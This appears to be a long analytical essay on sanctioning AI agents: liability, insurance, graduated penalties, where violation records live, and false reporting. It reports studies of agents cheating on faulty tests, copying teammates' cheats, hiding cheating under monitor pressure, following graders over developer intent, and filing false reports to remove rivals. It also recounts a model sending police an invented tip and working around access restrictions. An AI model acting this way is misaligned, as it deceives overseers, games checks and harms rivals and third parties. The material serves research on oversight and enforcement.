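Strict liability makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so the victim doesn't have to prove who should have foreseen the harm. The EU has moved partway toward this with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. They still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, although courts can ease that burden in difficult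 cases. Strict liability can't help a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the harm. Registering agents to a named operator would help, provided the registration is hard to fake.

Many operators could not pay even if a court found them liable. Suppose an operator with €20,000 runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing €1 million of damage, and a €2,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth buying, since the expected damage is €10,000 a year. But the operator can't lose more than €20,000, so their own expected loss is only €200 a year, and they have no financial reason to buy it. Raising the fine makes no difference once it exceeds what they own.

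Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer covering the full €1 million would have to charge about €10,000 a year without the safeguard and very little with it, so the operator would save money by buying the safeguard. If the insurer raises the premium after each claim, it applies a graduated sanction based on the operator's record. California already requires driverless car companies to show that they can cover $5 million in damages. Insurance for agents would be harder to price, because insurers have less history to draw on and an operator can change an agent's instructions the day after buying the policy. An insured operator might also become less careful, though a large deductible would reduce that problem.

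Legal penalties are slow as well. The DMV took six days to act on Waymo's latest construction-zone incident and 22 days to suspend Cruise, and a federal criminal fine for Cruise's false report came more than a year after the crash. An agent that sends one request a minute sends 8,640 in six days. None of the three replies solves this problem. A platform still has to limit the agent itself while somebody works out whom to penalise. A prompt notice to the operator may also do more good than a large fine a year later.

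Finally, a rich company may decide that the fine is worth paying. Suppose a company with €10 billion in turnover earns €50 million by breaking a rule under the AI Act's 3% tier, and has a 10% chance of being caught. The largest possible fine is €300 million, so the expected fine is at most €30 million. A repeat offender might face closer inspection, raising the odds of detection, but the fine could not exceed the ceiling.

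Taking away a permit is harder to treat as a business expense, since it removes the income that would have paid for the violation. Ayres and Braithwaite put this penalty at the top of their pyramid, and it was the one that mattered most to Cruise. But most AI agents need no permit to operate. Unless governments introduce one, the closest substitute is for a platform to ban an operator and all of its agents. This only works if the platform can tell which agents belong to the operator.

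## Do AI agents change their behaviour after a penalty?

Banning an operator and all of its agents works even if no agent notices, but a warning or a small fine can deter only if agents change their behaviour in response. The four views first disagree about whether they do. A penalty could affect an agent in three ways. The agent could read the threat before it acts. It could receive a penalty and adjust, using its working context or stored memory. Or a developer could train the model on penalties, which changes its weights. There is good evidence that many models respond to threats they read, but much less evidence that agents learn from penalties they receive.

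### Reading the threat

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two open models from 2024 role-play 10,000 invented people with traits such as age, income and education. Each person faced a single decision, such as whether to shoplift from a luxury store. Some prompts also gave the person's impression of how severely the law punishes the crime, on a scale from 0 to 5. When Qwen2.5-72B played residents of one developed country, about 1.2% stole if the prompt didn't mention punishment. Theft rose sharply if the prompt said people rarely got into trouble for it. It fell as the expected punishment grew, and reached zero at level 3, "serious consequences likely".

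This experiment tests only the threat of punishment, because no character was punished. It may also show only that the models can predict how threats affect people, such as shoplifters, and an agent doing its own job isn't making that kind of prediction.

A smaller simulation in the same paper more closely resembles the situation of an agent doing a job. A DeepSeek model was told to run a company and maximise profit, and it cut wages and safety spending where the law allowed. It responded to penalties by changing only the exact conduct they covered. When lawmakers closed a loophole, for example by raising a fine, the company switched to other methods that were still unregulated.

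A weak threat of punishment can lead to less compliance than no threat. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models from 2025 and 2026 as purchasing assistants. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. One version of the prompt stated only the requirement. Another added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the amount the company would save by breaking the rule. The table shows how often each model chose a certified supplier.

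| Model | No fine mentioned | Small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Five other models | 100% | 100% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The models did something similar, and they had rarely overlooked the rule. They mentioned it in their stated reasoning in 96% of the more than 6,000 violations across all the experiments.

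This is a problem if a sanction ladder's published first penalty is small. However, the agents in this experiment read about a single small fine with no heavier penalty after it. A ladder that also lists suspension and expulsion might not have the same effect, but the experiment didn't test one. It also can't separate the effect of a fine's size from the effect of the chance of paying it, because larger fines always came with more likely audits. Even the largest and most likely fine didn't make every model comply. When the prompt also said that certification wasn't mandatory, compliance ranged from 18% for Gemini 3 Flash to 100% for four other models.

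### Choosing whether to live under sanctions

An agent might respond to penalties by avoiding places that impose them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models available between January and March 2025. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give that member one.

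Sanctions could easily have made free-riding unprofitable. If all seven agents are in one group, each token contributed returns about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) to the agent that contributed it. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens gains about 15.4 tokens compared with contributing them all, but it loses 18 if each of the other six agents spends one token on punishing it.

| Player | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
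|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
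| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the others, and most of them avoided sanctions more often. But o3-mini at medium reasoning chose sanctions every time, so not all reasoning models avoid them. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run.

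The game provides little evidence about how agents react to punishment, because most models rarely punished. GPT-4o agents almost never did, yet none of them contributed five tokens or fewer. Agents also chose their own group, so more generous agents may simply have preferred the one with sanctions.

These models are roughly two years old, and the closest follow-up from 2026 used models of a similar age. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a similar ten-round game with the Qwen 2.5 family. People usually contribute less over the course of such a game because they see others free-riding. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, which suggests that they adjusted little to earlier rounds. None of this work tests whether current reasoning models still avoid sanctions. Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation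 varied 48-fold among 25 models, so a result from one family is a poor guide to the others.

### Receiving a penalty, or watching one

A more encouraging result comes from a donor game, in which agents decide how much to give to others at their own expense. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Vallinder and Hughes in which costly punishment helped agents running on one model sustain cooperation. But the game also selects agents over generations, so cooperation can improve because stingy strategies are eliminated, even if no punished agent changes its behaviour.

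Village penalties also taught the neighbours, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents likewise learn from what happens to their teammates. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It was told to report the fault and not to cheat by writing code to fit the test. It could also read a record of its teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. The figures below come from separate experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

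| What the agent's record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No accepted cheat | 44% |
| One accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat gives little protection once other agents have seen it. The audit note supports this because, if the experiments are comparable, it undid only about half of the increase that the accepted cheat caused. Agents learned of a reversal and a penalty from the same note, so the penalty may have contributed nothing.

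The 34% figure is harder to interpret because the normal rate of cheating varied. When agents could see no cheat, between 6% and 44% of them cheated, depending mainly on whether their instructions explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The reviewer's rejection may therefore have returned cheating to its normal level or left it several times higher. In another experiment, though, most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected.

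Cheats may spread partly because a record of a violation also shows other agents how to commit it. Japanese villagers who heard that someone had lost his load of grass as a penalty didn't learn a new way to break the rules. A platform that publishes its penalties might do better to leave out the details of the offence. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

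Plain warnings from honest teammates sometimes greatly reduced cheating. When agents could see one teammate's cheat without a label, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team's chat cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

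How much agents remembered also affected whether they cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then got a new problem and an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The experiment tested the effect of a bad example, not a penalty, but a penalty's effect could fade in the same way if the next session begins with only a few notes.

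### Training on penalties

*Institutional AI* proposes also using the market's sanctions in training. Developers would train a model to maximise its profit after penalties, so fines would affect the model's weights as well as the firm's accounts.

A penalty may teach a model to satisfy the detector rather than follow the rule. One model might avoid dividing a market with competitors because the rule forbids it, while another avoids whatever it expects the detector to penalise. As long as the detector is accurate, both behave identically and receive the same score, so training does not favour the model that follows the rule for its own sake. The two models behave differently only where the detector is wrong or absent.

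*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows what it believes the grader rewards or what it believes its developer prefers. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

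| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, regardless of what it believed its developers wanted. The model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, on average across 14 coding evaluations, although the trend varied between them. Højmark and colleagues studied intermediate versions without safety training, so the size of the effect in a released model could be quite different.

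They count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, so the concern also applies to sanctions. If a developer trains a model on a platform's penalties, the model may learn only what that platform punishes, and a clean record there would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Vaid describes a worse outcome from a 2025 study. Baker and colleagues penalised models during training for reasoning that revealed cheating, and models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but hid their intention.

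Training can still reduce violations substantially. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of a 2026 security test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model had behaved badly. The original model began the attack in 83% of replays, and newer Claude models did so in 0% to 13%. But the newer models differ from the original in many ways, and good behaviour in a replay of a known incident doesn't show how a model would behave in an unfamiliar one.

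### Why the market's ladder worked and the town's sanctions did not

Penalties seemed to work in the two-firm market, where severe collusion became rare. They seemed to fail in CoordX World, where the agent called Anchor kept committing crimes. However, the experiments differed in several ways.

| | Two-firm market | CoordX World |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed goal | Maximise long-run profit | For Anchor, create conflict |
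| What the penalty removed | Profit | Influence |
| Size of a penalty compared with the gain | Nothing for a warning, then 1.8 to 5 times | 2.6 times for intimidation |
| Detection | A program checked both firms every round | A victim or witness had to report the crime, and about a third did |
| Reminders | Status, penalties paid and the way back to good standing, in every prompt | General rules of enforcement |

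The agents' instructed goals most plausibly explain the difference. A fine took away what the firms were told to pursue, whereas Anchor was told to create conflict and treated a report as more conflict. The town's results partly support this explanation. All ten agents ran on the same Grok model under the same rules, but Anchor committed most of the crimes, so its profile must have mattered a great deal. Grok 4.1 Fast, which ran the violent original town, also obeyed the purchasing rule in every trial that Okamoto and colleagues ran with the small fine. But nobody has given Anchor a different goal and sanctioned it again, or told a firm in the market to seek conflict, so it remains a conjecture that the same sanctions would have worked on an agent pursuing Influence.

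The size of the penalties probably explains little. Once imposed, the town's penalty was larger relative to the gain than the market's first fine. But offenders in the town were penalised less often, because so many crimes went unreported. As a result, the expected penalty removed only about 86% of the gain from intimidation with certain proof, and 43% with witnesses.

Of these explanations, the two experiments varied only the certainty of detection, and only in part. In the third CoordX study, the other nine agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, though the announcement of certain proof may have caused the drop. Anchor committed 107 crimes with certain proof and 126 with witnesses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither version made detection nearly as certain as the market's automatic checks did. If software had reported every crime and proof had been certain,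 the expected cost of a crime would have been the full 2.6 times the gain, but the researchers didn't try this.

Any effect of the reminders is conjecture, because no one has run the market without its notices or the town with them. The firms' prompts also told them to explore many strategies before settling on one, so a fined firm already had a reason to change strategy.

The experiments also measured different things. The market study compared whole runs with and without the ladder. Firms read from the start that violations could bring penalties, so the threat may have changed their behaviour before any fine did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues looked at what an agent did after a sanction. In the third study, Anchor committed about one crime every two hours, and the typical wait between a sanction and its next crime was one hour, so it showed no sign of even a brief pause. The market study's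 logs record every fine, so a similar comparison would be possible there.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would penalise agents under either a flat or a graduated scheme with the same average penalty, and vary whether they remember being penalised. Suppose agents share a database and gain 10 points each time they exceed a quota. Monitors catch half of all violations, chosen at random. Under the flat scheme, an agent loses 25 points for every proven violation. Under the graduated scheme, the penalty is 0 points for the first proven violation, 10 for the second, 30 for the third, and 60 for each one after that. An agent caught four times loses 100 points under either scheme.

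An agent caught only once is fined 25 points under the flat scheme and nothing under the graduated one, so the two schemes can be equally severe for only one pattern of offending. A third scheme could fix this by drawing each fine at random from the same four amounts. The average fine would be 25 points for every offence, and any difference in behaviour from the graduated scheme would come from linking the fine to the agent's record.

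The table shows how many violations to expect in 20 opportunities from an agent that breaks the rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine for that violation.

| Scheme | Gain of 10 | Gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or random | 0 | 20 |
| Graduated, agent knows its record | About 4 | About 6 |
| Graduated, agent always believes its record is empty | 20 | 20 |

For a gain of 10, the flat fine works better because its expected cost of 12.5 deters even the first violation. For a gain of 20, the flat fine deters no violations, while the graduated fines eventually rise high enough to deter further ones. Memory matters only for the graduated scheme, which can't work without it. An agent that ignores fines would commit 20 violations in every case. If agents with a gain of 10 typically stopped after a single free warning, that would suggest that a warning teaches them something beyond the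 size of the penalty, as it did in the villages.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a related experiment that raises the value of finishing a task while keeping the rule the same. This would be useful because the better scheme here depends on the size of the gain.

The experiment should test three memory settings: a continuing session, a fresh session with no notes, and a fresh session in which the platform states the agent's record. If stating the record works as well as continuing the session, platforms can use it to make up for an agent's poor memory. Because monitoring is random, agents that broke the rule and escaped detection can serve as a control group for those that were caught. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of receiving a penalty from the effect of reading about one.

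The experiment would have ten groups of agents, one for each combination of the three schemes and three memory settings, plus one with no penalties. With 84 agents per group, the number Vaid used in most conditions, it would need 840 agents for each model, compared with 20,111 in Vaid's whole study. A final round in which agents know that nobody is monitoring the quota would show whether they had learned to respect the rule or to comply only when they expect a fine.

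## Who carries the record, and what a first violation shows

A platform can keep a record for an agent that remembers nothing, but graduated sanctions work only if the record is attached to something that still exists after the penalty. In a village, it was attached to the villager. For an AI agent, it could be attached to a session, an account, a model version or the operator, and each choice lets some violators escape or penalises somebody who did nothing wrong.

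### Four places to keep a record

| Record attached to | What clears it | Who can escape | Who may suffer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | A restart | Any violator | Hardly anyone |
| Agent account | A new account | An operator willing to register again | An operator who has since repaired the agent or replaced its model |
| Model version | A new version, or a switch to another model | An operator whose own instructions caused the violation | Everyone else who uses the model |
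| Operator | A new company or a false name | An operator who can hide behind one | Sound agents run by the same operator |

A session record is enough for limits within one task, such as a maximum number of blocked tool calls. For longer periods, the obvious choice is to attach the record to an account. Johnson's protocol identifies each agent by its API key, a code the agent's software sends with every request. The key never changes, and nobody can delete entries from its history. But an operator could build a good history with a careful model and then switch to a cheaper one under the same key, and the platform would still trust the account.

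A developer whose "Model A" is under sanction might deploy "Model A.1", with a 1% shift in its parameters, to reset its reputation. Idowu and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced its planks, and point out that there is no accepted standard for when a changed model becomes a new one. The size of the change is probably the wrong thing to measure, since a small adjustment might remove a fault that a large one might leave in place. Rerunning the task that led to the violation would be more informative.

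Who should carry the record depends on what caused the violation. If agents from many operators make the same mistake with the same model, the model is probably the cause. If only one operator's agents make it, that operator's instructions are a more likely cause. A platform can make this comparison only if it stores the account, the model and the operator with every violation. This takes almost no extra space, and the platform can decide later whether to count violations by account, model or operator.

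### What a free new name costs everyone else

Online communities had trouble with disposable identities long before AI agents existed. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in a support group. The group threw her out, and she turned up in other groups with new stories.

In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the whole history of every name. If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps nearly everybody honest: cheat anyone who broke the rule in the last round, and cooperate with everyone else. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, drop the name and meet the next partner as a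 newcomer with no record. A player who does this every round earns twice as much as an honest one.

The remedy is to treat newcomers badly. Established players cheat newcomers in some of their meetings, and newcomers put up with it until they have a history of their own. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. Anyone who drops a name has to pay the dues again, so cheating stops being profitable, but honest newcomers pay as well. The average income per round falls from 1 to

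$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of players who leave each round, with newcomers taking their places. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, provided $\alpha$ is below 0.3.

The income lost to distrust of newcomers depends heavily on how long players stay. If 1% leave each round, a typical player stays for 100 rounds and the loss is about 0.5% of the possible income. If 25% leave each round, a typical player stays for four rounds and the loss is 14%. Operators often start an agent for a single job and then discard it, so many agent populations are probably closer to the second case or have even higher turnover.

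Dues are milder in practice. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods. Under Johnson's protocol, a new agent has the lowest possible voting weight and can't review or dispute entries, and its contributions are queued for extra scrutiny.

However, these dues probably discourage a well-regarded agent from registering again much more than a badly regarded one. Johnson's reputation score starts at 0.5. An agent with two good outcomes and four bad ones scores about 0.38, so it can raise its score by registering again. It would have to serve the newcomer period a second time, but an agent with such a poor score may have no privileges left to lose.

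A lenient ladder of sanctions makes throwaway accounts more valuable. Suppose an operator gains 10 from each violation, the platform catches every violation, and the early steps are only warnings. The operator gets 10 from each account if the platform bans it at the first violation, and 40 if the ban comes at the fourth. A new account therefore has to cost four times as much under the lenient ladder to make throwaway accounts unprofitable. Honest newcomers pay that price too, and those with only one small job to do might not join.

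A registration fee is the simplest way to raise the price of a new identity, and it wastes nothing, since the money only changes hands. But one fee can't suit everybody. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A wealthy player gains 1 by cheating once, so the fee has to be about 100 to cancel the gain. A poor player who stays for the usual ten rounds can earn only 10. A fee like this would keep out a student with one agent but might not trouble a company with thousands.

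Friedman and Resnick also mention a deposit that players forfeit if they misbehave. They prefer the plain fee because a deposit needs a central authority to judge misbehaviour, and internet users in 2001 often distrusted such authorities. A platform that runs a sanction ladder already judges misbehaviour, so a refundable deposit seems the better choice there. Honest operators would get their money back unless a false positive cost them the deposit.

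They propose a certificate that each person can obtain only once for each community. A trusted intermediary checks who the applicant is, then signs the certificate without seeing the pseudonym on it. This is like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. Other members can verify that the holder has only one certified pseudonym in the community, but not who the holder is. Members without a certificate can still take part, but others have good reason to distrust them.

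For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator, since anyone can copy an agent. An operator could then run 1,000 agents under one record without revealing its name. The platform could ban that operator, but a victim seeking compensation wouldn't know whom to sue. The scheme also needs a rule about who counts as one applicant. Otherwise, a company could set up 50 subsidiaries and get 50 certificates.

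### A thousand copies

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and the platform tolerates three detected violations per record. If each copy has its own record, the copies can commit 3,000 detected violations before the platform bans any of them. If they share a record, they can commit three. If the platform catches only half of all violations, the true totals are about 6,000 and six.

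Pooling closes the loophole, but it can ruin an honest operator with a large fleet. At the 2% rate of false accusations from the earlier comparison of strict and graduated penalties, an honest operator with one agent would collect four accusations in about 200 rounds. One with 1,000 copies would collect about 20 in the first round, and the platform would immediately ban the whole fleet.

A pooled limit therefore has to grow with the fleet's workload. For 1,000 copies, the platform might allow 40 accusations per round. If errors are independent, an honest fleet would exceed that limit in fewer than one round in 10,000, while a fleet in which every copy cheated would exceed it at once. But an operator who knew the limit could let about 40 copies cheat each round and have a fair chance of staying within it. Half of them would escape detection, and the rest would be hard to distinguish from the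 usual 20 errors. Also keeping a separate record for each copy would help, unless the operator rotated the cheating among them.

Innocent operators suffer more if the platform pools records by model version. Suppose 500 operators use the same model and one of them instructs it to flood a shared database. A ban on the model would also stop the 499 who did nothing wrong. Idowu and colleagues see a similar risk when investigators can't trace a violation's cause, since an organisation may then be sanctioned for emergent behaviour it never programmed. Restricting every copy makes more sense when the fault is in software they share, as it probably was in Waymo's cars.

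### What one violation is evidence of

Leniency after a first violation is reasonable if good agents commit many of the first violations. Let $b$ be the share of agents that are bad, $r_B$ the rate at which bad agents cheat and $r_G$ the rate at which good ones do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agent caught cheating is a bad one is

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{violation})=\frac{b\,r_B}{b\,r_B+(1-b)\,r_G}$$

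Suppose 10% of agents are bad and cheat on 20% of their tasks, while the others cheat on 5%. If 1,000 agents do one task each, about 20 bad agents and 45 good ones will cheat. An agent caught cheating therefore has a 31% chance of being bad, and more than two-thirds of bans would fall on good agents.

Actual models can differ far more than this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. One task was to free up space in a shared build cache, which is a small common-pool resource. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

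The table applies Bayes' rule to the case where a platform can't see which model an agent runs on. In every row, one agent in ten is of the type that cheats more.

| Type that cheats more | Type that cheats less | Chance of the first type after one violation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 20% | Invented, 5% | 31% | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0% | Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1% | 18% | 30% |
| Grok 4.7, 50.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | 88% | 99.8% |
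| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | 90% | 99.9% |

The last row has the highest and lowest scores in the tracker. A single violation in the row for Grok 4.7 is as strong evidence as three in the invented example, and either would bring the probability to 88%. So the number of warnings an agent deserves depends on the mix of agents on the platform, and a ladder of sanctions copied from elsewhere could easily have too many or too few steps.

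If a platform does know which model an agent runs on, it needn't wait for a violation. It could put tighter limits on every Grok 4.7 agent from the start. These limits would be another form of dues, and they would be hard on an operator whose instructions had already corrected the habit.

These probabilities are less certain than they look. Gray Swan repeated each scenario variant only five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal notes that the range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. False positives also matter a lot when good agents rarely cheat. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of clean runs, the 88% for Grok 4.7 would fall to 67%.

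Monitors also miss violations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the rates it found as lower bounds because some cheating may go undetected. If a monitor misses half of the cheating by good and bad agents alike, the 31% in the invented example doesn't change, because both detected rates halve. But if it catches all of the cheating by good agents and only half of the cheating by bad agents, who hide it better, the figure falls to 18%.

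An agent's clean runs are evidence too. In the invented example, an agent that completes 19 clean tasks before its first violation has less than a 2% chance of being bad. This assumes that bad agents cheat at the same rate from the beginning, so the calculation fails if an agent or operator behaves well at first to earn trust.

Combining several violations like this also assumes that they are independent, meaning that for an agent of a given type, one violation doesn't make another more likely. Violations by copies of the same model probably aren't independent. Johnson argues that when agents sharing a model vote, their judgments are correlated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten copies break a rule because of the same badly worded web form, the platform learns little more than it would from one.

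Cheating can also spread from agent to agent. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose good agents cheat 44% of the time after seeing a neighbour do it, and bad agents 60% of the time. A violation then raises the chance that an agent is bad only from 10% to 13%. When a whole team starts cheating, the platform learns more from finding which agent cheated first than from counting violations.

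### Severity and delay

Even a 31% chance that an agent is bad can justify suspending it if the next violation would do enough damage. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent is bad, $V$ the harm a bad agent would do before the platform next catches it, and $W$ the cost of wrongly suspending a good agent. If bad agents ignore warnings, the platform should skip the warning when

$$pV > (1-p)W$$

$V$ has to be more than 2.25 times as large as $W$ at 31%, but only about 0.14 times as large at 88%.

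Slow detection increases $V$. Suppose a bad agent breaks a rule once a day and does 1 unit of harm each time, while a wrongful suspension does 20 units of harm. Suspension is then better than a warning when $V$ exceeds 45 if the probability that the agent is bad is 31%, or 2.8 if it is 88%. If the platform catches violations within a day, $V$ is 1 and a warning is better in both cases, but if detection takes two months, $V$ is about 60 and suspension is better in both.

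Delays that long do happen. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It submitted an invented tip to a site where the public can send Philadelphia's police information about unsolved killings.

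Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's message, which reported "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description. The police said the tip had been flagged as spam and that nobody had passed it on for investigation. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

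It isn't obvious how severe this violation was. It did almost no harm, but a false tip about a murder could waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person. A penalty based on actual harm would have depended on how the police happened to sort their messages. The harm such an action would typically cause is a better basis, because it reflects what the agent did.

The instructions were also incomplete. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. The sensible remedy for a missing rule is to add it, and penalizing the agent would help little. Other actions in the report are harder to explain by a missing rule. Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data.

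Anthropic skipped milder measures and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This presumably interrupted many evaluations in which nothing had gone wrong. It still seems right, because milder measures are useful only if somebody notices the next violation, and Anthropic had just learned that it might not.

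Late detection also makes it unclear how many offences to count. If an agent breaks a rule daily for two months before anyone looks, its record will show about 60 violations, enough to reach the top of almost any ladder. Those violations are good evidence of how the agent behaves, so the platform should restrict it at once. But they all happened before the first warning, so they don't show that the operator ignored one, and any fine on the operator should be the fine for a first offence.

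A platform that skips the warning doesn't have to suspend the agent fully, since it can remove only the permission the agent misused. Where new identities are easy to get, warnings and bans are both useless against an agent that will return under a new name, and a harsher first penalty only gives its operator more reason to register again. The platform then has to limit what every new account can do, including those of honest operators.

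## Can agents turn the penalty system against others?

A record of violations is only as accurate as the reports that go into it. In Ostrom's cases, many reports came from other users, some of whom had a motive to lie. At Castellón, for example, accusers received a share of the fine. Competing AI agents can have a stronger motive, because a successful report may remove a rival. In simulations published in July 2026, some agents filed false reports against competitors without being trained or told to. The remedy that worked most consistently was to give less and less weight to reports from agents whose earlier reports had proved false. This is a graduated sanction that works even if the agent doesn't learn from it.

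### Marketers, chatbots and fishers

Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. To make the bad ones, the researchers finetuned a model, meaning they trained it further, on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code. These examples had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reporting rivals, but earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The agents competed in three settings:

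- **Marketing.** Each agent advertises a product on a shared platform. In every round, 64 simulated users each choose one favourite post or none. The rules come from Meta's advertising standards and ban deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbots.** Agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's usage policies.
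- **Fishery.** Each agent takes up to 100 fish a round from a lake that can hold 3,000. The rules come from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

Agents could report as many others as they liked in each round, giving a written reason. They were told that reporting violations was everyone's responsibility and warned that a report might get its target banned. Agents saw a list of banned agents, but not who had reported whom or which reports the system had upheld. A simulation lasted 15 rounds unless the fish ran out or fewer than two agents remained.

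In the simplest version, a single report removed its target. Among the marketers and chatbots, the finetuned bad agents filed more false reports than accurate ones, while good agents rarely filed false ones. One marketer planned to report an agent whose product competed with its own because "it's always good to eliminate competition". The researchers found the same pattern when they built the agents from a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. Bad agents also filed more false reports when the researchers doubled the bad training data to 20,000 examples.

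In the fishery, the finetuned bad agents mostly filed accurate reports. Incentives probably explain much of the difference from the marketing contest. In the contest, each simulated user chooses at most one post, so removing any rival frees up attention, and an honest agent with a popular post is a better target than a cheat whose posts nobody reads. In the fishery, the worst offender is also the most damaging competitor. The lake replaces at most 225 fish a round, or about 14 for each of the 16 agents. An agent that takes 100 uses up seven agents' shares, so its rivals gain far more by removing it than by removing an honest fisher.

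Violations were also easier to see in the fishery, because every agent could read how much the others had caught. Recognising a misleading advertisement takes more judgement. Accusations may also have been accurate more often simply because more fishers were guilty. In samples of transcripts that an AI judge examined closely, 70% of fishers broke a rule at some point, compared with 38% of marketers. But 62% of chatbots did too, and the bad agents among them still filed mostly false reports, so the number of guilty agents can't be the whole explanation. The researchers didn't vary visibility and incentives separately, so the relative importance of the two is unknown.

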